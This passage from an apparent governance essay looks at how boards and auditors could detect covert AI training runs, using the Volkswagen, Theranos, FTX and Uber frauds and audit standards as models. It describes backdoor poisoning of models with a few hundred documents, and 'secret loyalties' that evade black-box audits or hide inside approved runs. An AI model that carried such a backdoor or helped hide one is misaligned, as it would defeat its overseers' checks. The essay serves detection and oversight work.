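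At least two Volkswagen employees also asked IAV, an outside engineering firm that had worked on the software, to delete its files. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. IAV later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to a $35 million fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV lists the firm's failure to come forward voluntarily and in time among the relevant facts. A supplier's records are less useful as a check on a customer when the supplier depends this heavily on that customer.

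The Volkswagen case resembles a secret loyalty, which also changes what a product does without noticeably raising its cost. Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash when it pleaded guilty, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, so the deception had not caused a shortfall that would have exposed it. But anyone could buy or rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, whereas outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company.

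### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed its portable device could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The device could do only a small number of tests. The company ran most of the others on ordinary machines from other manufacturers, some of which it modified, according to the complaint summarized in BioCentury's *SEC charges Theranos with fraud*. The SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018) puts the money raised through the fraud at more than $700 million.

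Many employees at Theranos knew part of the truth. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, described how it kept its engineers and chemists apart and put its own devices in a restricted room, away from the commercial machines. An engineer might know that a device kept breaking down without knowing that patients were getting results from it.

The clearest evidence was in the laboratory's own data. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two recent graduates who worked with the devices, saw results that contradicted the company's claims. In one check of the syphilis test, the device identified only about 65% of known positive samples, and in a second round about 80%, while Theranos claimed 95%.

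Shultz took his concerns to Holmes in 2014. The company's president, Ramesh Balwani, replied with an insulting email, and Shultz resigned. Shultz also had access to the board, which hardly any junior employee has. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, was a director, but he believed Holmes.

His fellow directors included another former secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a former defense secretary, William Perry, and a future one, James Mattis. The board had very little expertise in laboratory testing. A director could still have sent samples from the same patient to Theranos and to an ordinary laboratory and compared the results, but he would have had to doubt Holmes first. She held nearly all the shareholder votes, so she could have replaced the directors if they had turned against her.

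Shultz, Cheung and a former laboratory director became sources for Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015, about two years after Theranos began testing the public's blood in drugstores. Cheung had also written to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and its inspectors found serious problems. Theranos threatened to sue Shultz for talking, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

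### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm called Alameda. FTX told customers that their money was safe and that its other businesses wouldn't use it. But many customers sent their deposits to bank accounts Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money on things including investments, property and political donations.

FTX's software also treated Alameda differently from every other customer. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), a review for the bankruptcy court, explains that Alameda could let its balance fall below zero and had a $65 billion line of credit. It was also exempt from automatic liquidation, in which the exchange sells a customer's holdings once losses get too large. FTX's customers lost about $8 billion.

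Investigators concluded that only a small group of executives took part in the central fraud. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and three colleagues pleaded guilty. One of them, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had recorded an estimated $10 billion shortfall in her private notes as early as March 2022, according to ForkLog.

FTX's ordinary business records were so poor that they would have been little help to an honest director. The company didn't have a complete list of its employees. Daniel (2023) reports that executives joked about losing track of millions of dollars. Chapman (2022) reports that John Ray, who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy and had previously overseen Enron's, said he had never seen such a "complete failure" of corporate control. Ray told the court that supervisors had approved payments by replying with emojis in a chat, and that many of the group's companies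 had never held a board meeting.

Two senior company lawyers came close to discovering the fraud in the summer of 2022. They learned that Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation but missed what the exemption made possible. Investigators found no evidence that one of them, Ryne Miller, realized Alameda was spending customers' money. The other, Can Sun, testified that he didn't know the exemption let Alameda withdraw customer funds until an executive told him on November 7, four days before the bankruptcy.

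Other employees did complain, and Cleary reports that FTX paid seven whistleblowers more than $25 million in settlements. A lawyer at Alameda raised concerns about how it handled customer funds, lost the job after less than three months, and received $2 million. Another whistleblower alleged that FTX was mixing customers' money with its own. An executive wrote to Bankman-Fried about investors being misled. Daniel Friedberg, one of the company's top lawyers, told the executive to apologize, and the executive later settled for more than $16 million.

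The first whistleblower on Cleary's list had worked at FTX's American exchange for less than two months on a salary of $200,000 a year, so the $1.8 million settlement was more than 50 times what the employee could have earned in that time. FTX then hired the whistleblower's own lawyers for more than $200,000 a month. They produced one three-page memo before the bankruptcy.

FTX kept no log of complaints, so investigators used these payments to find the whistleblowers, going through every severance agreement. Directors of an AI company could do the same while the company is still running by asking for a list of every departing employee who received more than, say, a year's salary in severance.

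A news report, rather than any of the complaints, brought FTX down. On November 2, 2022, CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which consisted largely of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11, about three and a half years after the exchange opened. The fraud had left FTX in debt to customers who could ask for their money at any time, whereas a covert training run on chips the company has already paid for leaves no such debt.

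### Uber

In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber's data storage and took the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 57 million users, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). They also took about 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating a very similar breach of Uber's data from 2014.

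According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of employees then tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a confidentiality agreement that described the theft as research. Uber paid them $100,000 through its "bug bounty" program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. The payment was about ten times the program's usual maximum reward but only about 0.003% of Uber's revenue that year, so a finance analyst looking at the company's total spending would not have noticed it.

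Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement. He didn't tell the general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. She had the authority to insist that Uber inform the FTC, but colleagues who might have told her thought she already knew.

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the fall of 2017. Sullivan told him about the breach but claimed that the hackers hadn't downloaded any data. He also misrepresented when Uber had paid them and left out the amount. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach that November, 13 months after it happened. The Ninth Circuit doesn't explain how he found out, but news reports at the time credited an outside law firm that the board had hired to look into Sullivan's team. The payment record showed the date and the amount, so it was probably more useful for checking Sullivan's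 story than for starting the inquiry.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, namely the hack. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Neither conviction was for misleading Uber's general counsel or chief executive.

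### The four cases side by side

In the table, the first people to notice are those first known to have objected or raised the problem. The time to exposure runs from the design of Volkswagen's software, the public launches of Theranos's tests and FTX's exchange, and the Uber breach.

| Case | Cost relative to the company | Number who knew | Records that existed | First to notice | Time to exposure |
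|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Probably under 0.1% of a year's research spending | At least six supervisors, probably dozens of engineers | Software, emails, presentations | Engineers, in 2006 | 9 years |
| Theranos | Most of the business depended on the claims | Two leaders fully, many employees in part | Test results | Laboratory staff | 2 years |
| FTX | $8 billion, a quarter of its highest valuation | Four executives | Software, account balances, private notes | Employees who then received settlements | 3.5 years |
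| Uber | 0.003% of a year's revenue | The security chief, his group and the chief executive | Payment, confidentiality agreements, messages | Security staff, after the hackers made contact | 13 months |

Records existed in every case, and most were accurate. The people who saw them usually lacked either the power to act or the context to understand them. Volkswagen's engineers and Theranos's laboratory staff knew what was wrong but couldn't stop it. FTX's lawyers were senior enough to act but misunderstood what they had learned.

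The Volkswagen secret involved more people than FTX's and lasted more than twice as long. Even so, the formula for leaks discussed earlier gives only a 58% chance of exposure within nine years if 50 people knew and each was as likely to talk as a member of Google's Dragonfly project. The number 50 is a guess, and Volkswagen's engineers may have been less likely to talk because many had worked on the software themselves.

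Exposure came from outside in three cases, although employees helped at Volkswagen and Theranos. At Uber it followed a change of leadership. A new chief executive has no reason to protect a predecessor's secret and wants to avoid blame for it. A company can also catch its own executives, as WorldCom's internal auditors did when they found the fraud there.

Most of the outsiders in these cases could test the product, as researchers did by driving Volkswagen's cars, or had something to lose, like the FTX customers who wanted their money back. A model used only inside the company has no customers, so changes of leadership may matter more for exposing covert runs. Whenever a chief executive, finance chief or head of infrastructure leaves, the board could have the successor compare the past year's largest computing jobs with the approved projects.

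### The concealments nobody knows about

These four cases are known because the concealment failed, as are the exposed secrets on which the formula for leaks is based. Executives who successfully hid something similar may have used better methods and left fewer records, so the cases can show how concealment fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Research on who discovers fraud is also limited to frauds that someone reported. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive a financial reward. Three of the cases above fit these findings well.

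*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), a later paper by the same economists, estimates how many frauds go undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors looked at them with suspicion. The paper compares the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies that had used other auditors. It counts only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny couldn't have deterred them.

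If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny had exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then:

share normally detected = rate found at other companies ÷ rate found at former Andersen clients

In an invented example, investigators find fraud at 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients. Normal scrutiny would then detect a third of all frauds, or fewer if the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients also missed some.

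The economists' best estimate is that about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. From this they calculate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14%. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that normal scrutiny detected only a quarter of frauds and that one company in seven was committing one. The later figures imply less fraud, but after nearly a decade of revision they still indicate that most frauds go undetected.

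Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom, so its clients may have been more dishonest than other companies, in which case the method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no difference between Andersen's clients and similar companies, for example in how often they had to correct their accounts. The estimated share of fraud that is detected also depends on what counts as fraud, ranging from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounting. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so no court confirmed those alleged frauds.

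The one-third estimate doesn't directly apply to covert training runs. Securities fraud means misleading investors, and when a share price falls sharply, lawyers search the company's past statements for grounds to sue. A covert run with correct accounting might not mislead investors or lower the share price, so fewer people would be looking for it. However, colleagues might notice a large run because it occupies thousands of chips they want to use.

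No covert frontier run is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none has taken place. If each run independently had a one-in-three chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be (2/3)², or 44%, for two runs and 13% for five.

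## Cover stories and the records that would contradict them

An analyst or director who finds ten million unexplained chip-hours will usually start by asking management what they were for. Management will probably have an answer, and often it will be true. But under *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence, auditors of listed US companies can't base a conclusion solely on answers from a company's own staff.

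A checker can test an explanation by working out what else would have happened if it were true. If a company's chips were serving more customers, for example, they would also have produced more answers, and the company would have sent more bills. The table lists five explanations a company's leaders might give.

| Explanation | Records that should agree | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in customer use | Tokens served, customers' bills, data leaving the network | Serving team, billing staff, cloud provider |
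| A larger version of an approved run | The approval and its date, tokens used in training, checkpoints | Board secretary, training engineers, storage administrators |
| Evaluation or synthetic data work | Test scores, stored text, later runs that used the text | Evaluation team, data team, storage administrators |
| A security project few may know about | Access list, approval, name of a director who knows | Security officers, board secretary |
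| Work for an affiliated company | Contract, invoice, payment, matching entry in the affiliate's books | Finance staff and auditors of both companies |

The checker should get management's explanation for the chip use in writing before she requests the records. If management first attributes it to customer growth and then, when the bills don't match, says the chips were running evaluations, she has good reason to investigate further.

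### Growth in customer use

At $2 each, ten million chip-hours cost $20 million. If they were used to serve customers, they should have brought in about $136 million at Anthropic's ratio of sales to serving costs in the first half of 2026. A lack of those sales wouldn't disprove the explanation, because the company might have cut its prices or given a new product away.

Free users still generate tokens, though. The checker could compare chip-hours per token served for each model before and after the increase. If chip-hours rose by 30% and tokens by only 5%, either serving became much less efficient or some of the chips were doing something else. A drop in efficiency that large would have worried the serving engineers, so they should remember it.

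Billing records are especially good evidence because auditors already examine them closely. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), a standard on confirming information with outside parties, notes that auditors should presume a risk of fraud in revenue and mentions asking customers to confirm the terms of their contracts. An executive who invented sales to account for the chips would be committing accounting fraud, even if keeping the training run secret was lawful.

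### A larger version of an approved run

Suppose the board approved a model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, so the run needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 42 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. Management now says the run grew and used ten million more chip-hours.

If so, the model should have trained on about 4.8 trillion extra tokens or be about a quarter larger than planned. Training software normally counts the tokens, and engineers can read the model's size from any checkpoint. The checker should also look at when someone approved the extension, because an approval from before the extra training began is much better evidence than one from after the director asked about it.

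If the model's size and token count are as planned, the run may have been slow. A drop in utilization from 40% to 32% would also use up ten million chip-hours, and 32% is not unusual. The training logs should then show fewer tokens per second or long interruptions. If they show neither, the chip-hours were used for something else.

### Evaluation and synthetic data

Evaluation and synthetic data generation both produce text, so the checker can estimate how much text there should be. For each token, running the same model takes about two FLOP per weight, or 10¹² FLOP. At 10% utilization, each chip would generate about 100 tokens a second. Ten million chip-hours would yield about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 14 terabytes of text.

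A team that says it was generating synthetic data should be able to produce a dataset of about that size or explain what happened to the rest. An honest team might keep only one solution in ten and discard the wrong answers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample and logging every filter staff apply to the data. With these records, the checker could count the discarded samples too.

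To check whether evaluations explain the chip-hours, she would look for scores. A test with 10,000 questions and 50,000 tokens per answer takes 500 million tokens, so 3.6 trillion tokens would cover 7,200 tests. A company could conceivably run that many by giving 120 tests to each of 60 versions of its models, but it should then have 7,200 sets of scores. If she finds only 300, evaluations explain about 4% of the chip-hours.

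A matching amount of text doesn't rule out hidden post-training, because reinforcement learning also generates a lot of text. The checker would still need to look for new checkpoints.

### A security project

Management may tell the checker that the project is restricted and that she isn't allowed to know more. That answer gives her no facts to compare with other records.

The security explanation is often true. Banerjee and Aarne advise companies to split the filtering of training data among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole process. But Forethought expects some leaders to cite security when they demand exclusive access to the best models.

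Even when a company needs to hide what a project does, it seldom needs to hide the project's size from every director. The director the board picks to be briefed on all restricted projects could tell her colleagues only the projects' total chip-hours. If the projects she knows about used 6 million chip-hours, but the scheduler shows 16 million under restricted project codes, the other 10 million went to work she wasn't told about. The security officers' access lists would help her find out who did it.

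Forethought would also have companies inform a significant number of employees, even when publishing the information would endanger national security or trade secrets. Most companies would probably refuse, but they would find it hard to justify keeping a project secret from every independent director.

### Work for an affiliated company

Companies with the same owner or chief executive often trade with each other, and genuine trade leaves records at both companies. EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports $729 Million in SpaceX Receivables as Directors Review Ties* (2026) describes a filing in which Tesla reported $626 million in revenue from selling batteries to SpaceX. SpaceX still owed Tesla $729 million, mostly for products awaiting delivery. Tesla's board had asked directors without a personal interest to review the relationship.

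Ten million chip-hours of work for an affiliate should likewise appear as a charge of about $20 million in one company's books and an equal cost in the other's. If neither company recorded it, either the work never took place or the company did it for free, and the directors would want to know in both cases.

When two companies' books match, that is weaker evidence if one person controls both. An outside supplier is a better source, as Nvidia was when Musk sent Tesla's chips to X. Even if the paperwork is in order, the run could be covert if the invoice lists only "computing services" and the board doesn't know the affiliate received a frontier model.

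### A hidden purpose inside an approved run

All of these checks rely on finding a missing or mismatched record. They fail if leaders hide a purpose inside a run the board has approved, because the cost, chips and staff all match the plan. Only the data, the code or the model could reveal the hidden purpose.

Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models with up to 13 billion weights a backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 would make up about one part in 80 million of the 20-trillion-token run above. Training on them would take one chip about half an hour. A subtle loyalty would presumably need more examples, but even a thousand times as many would use about 500 of the run's 42 million chip-hours.

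*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found in experiments with small models that questioning a model revealed almost nothing about its loyalty unless the tester already knew whom it favored, but checking the training data flagged many of the bad examples.

Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced both, and that code's commit history, which records who changed what and when. Inserting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which would be much easier to spot with all these details. If a company won't give outsiders this much access, Forethought suggests that an internal team do the full audit and outside auditors do a more limited one.

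Even full access may not settle the question. A checksum can show that nobody has altered a finished model, but it is much less useful during training, when the weights are supposed to change. Saving a copy after every update would help, but 100,000 copies of a trillion-weight model would fill 200 petabytes. Auditors can't easily check the run by repeating it, because training doesn't produce exactly the same model twice, according to Banerjee and Aarne. They also warn that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text looks harmless, so reading the training data might not be enough.

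Sometimes inspecting the model would reveal nothing. A chief executive could have his staff build an honest model with the board's approval while secretly planning to keep its best abilities for himself. The evidence would appear only after training, in the logs of who uses the model. Forethought recommends reviewing such logs with each user's role and duties in mind. Heavy use by the chief executive's office would be suspicious if the safety team had no access to the model.

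### Why five checks can be worth only one

Suppose a finance analyst, an internal auditor, an external auditor, a safety evaluator and a director each have a 30% chance of noticing a covert run. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If all five rely on figures from one executive, the probability stays near 30%. It could be lower if the executive knows what the five look for.

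Most companies are probably somewhere in between. The table assumes that observers who share a source succeed or fail together, and that separate sources are fully independent.

| Separate sources behind the five observers | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 83% |

The second source adds 21 percentage points, while the fifth adds only seven. Ten more observers who read the same executive's figures would add nothing. Similarly, the auditing standard *AS 1105* warns that collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality.

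The 30% figure is illustrative and may be too high. Dyck and colleagues estimated that one-third of corporate frauds are detected, but that rate combines everyone who might detect them. If five independent observers together had a one-in-three chance of detecting a fraud, each would have only about an 8% chance.

Adding observers can also make each one less careful. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear plants could reduce security, partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. Uber's staff similarly assumed that the general counsel already knew about the breach. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

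The same formula gives a rough idea of who is right in this case. Five independent observers do better than one observer with a 30% chance as long as each has at least a 7% chance. People would have to become very careless before adding observers backfired. A company can still reduce that risk by making a named person responsible for each check.

### Making the records independent

The first measure is to divide record-keeping among people who report to different executives. Separating teams works well against a rogue vice president, and Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. But every team at a company ultimately reports to the chief executive, so a copy of the job log should go to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a head of internal audit appointed by the audit committee. Write-once storage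 would prevent the infrastructure team from altering the copy.

A second independent source could be direct statements from suppliers to the audit committee, like the cloud providers' job reports discussed earlier. *AS 2310* sets out a procedure that a committee could borrow:

1. The auditor, not the company, chooses what to ask about.
2. She sends the request directly to someone at the supplier who knows the answer.
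3. The supplier replies directly to her. If the reply goes to anyone else, she asks the supplier to send it again.
4. If the supplier doesn't reply, she follows up and then looks for other evidence.

She can also leave the figure blank for the cloud provider to fill in. A provider asked whether the company reserved 200,000 chips may agree without checking, but one asked how many chips the company reserved has to look up the number. The PCAOB considers blank requests potentially more reliable but warns that fewer recipients may answer them because filling them in takes more work.

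Sending the statements through management would defeat much of the purpose. When a company passes on a supplier's data electronically, *AS 1105* requires auditors to find out how the company handled it, and then to test either the data for changes or the controls over it. PCAOB (2025) says auditors can adjust this work to the level of risk. Direct statements can go wrong too. In a notice the SEC published, the PCAOB said it had rewritten its confirmation standard partly because inspectors kept finding problems and some auditors had failed to keep control of the process.

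The supplier also has to be independent in practice. *AS 2310* directs auditors to consider anything they know about a supplier's objectivity. By that test, a statement from IAV, which Volkswagen half owned, would have been much weaker evidence than one from an unrelated engineering firm.

The third measure is to compare chip-hours with approved work every quarter, whether or not anyone is suspicious. A director who asks for the scheduler log just once is implicitly accusing someone. If the comparison is routine, nobody has to justify it, and the checkers learn what a normal quarter looks like, which should make each of them more likely to recognize an abnormal one. If three independent observers each have a 50% chance of noticing, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. That is slightly better than five independent observers at 30% each, which gives about 83%.

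Exposing a secret loyalty inside an approved run would require the much bigger step of giving people outside the project access to its data and code.

### Costs and objections

Executives would reasonably worry that a list of the largest jobs could reveal trade secrets, such as when the next model is coming and how big it will be, and that each additional reader could leak it. The company could limit the risk by giving checkers only job numbers, dates, chip-hours and approval numbers. A cloud provider could write a statement without learning anything new, since it already has the figures. Training data and code are far more sensitive, and examining them in a secure environment would make checking slower and more expensive.

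False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose a company runs 1,000 fairly large jobs a quarter, and clerical mistakes leave 2% of them without a valid approval number. The checkers would investigate 20 innocent jobs every quarter. If a covert run took place once in 25 years, that would be about 2,000 false alarms for each real one, and the checkers would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the real one came.

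Checking only jobs above one million chip-hours would greatly reduce false alarms. With 30 such jobs a quarter, the same error rate would produce one false alarm about every five months. Checkers would still catch the six-week covert project if they added up its restarts, but they would miss a loyalty fine-tune, because even a hundred attempts take only about 170,000 chip-hours in total.

Approvals also slow down research. Scientists often change their plans, and many would resent having to ask a committee before each experiment. A company could give each team a block of chip-hours for small jobs and require separate approval only for large ones. Forethought concedes that many security measures reduce productivity or create legal risk, and argues that companies under pressure are more likely to keep the efficient ones.

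A determined chief executive might still try to abolish the checks, which would be easy if they were only an internal policy. But if the supplier's contract required the audit committee's consent to stop the statements, he would have to ask the committee, and its members would want to know why.
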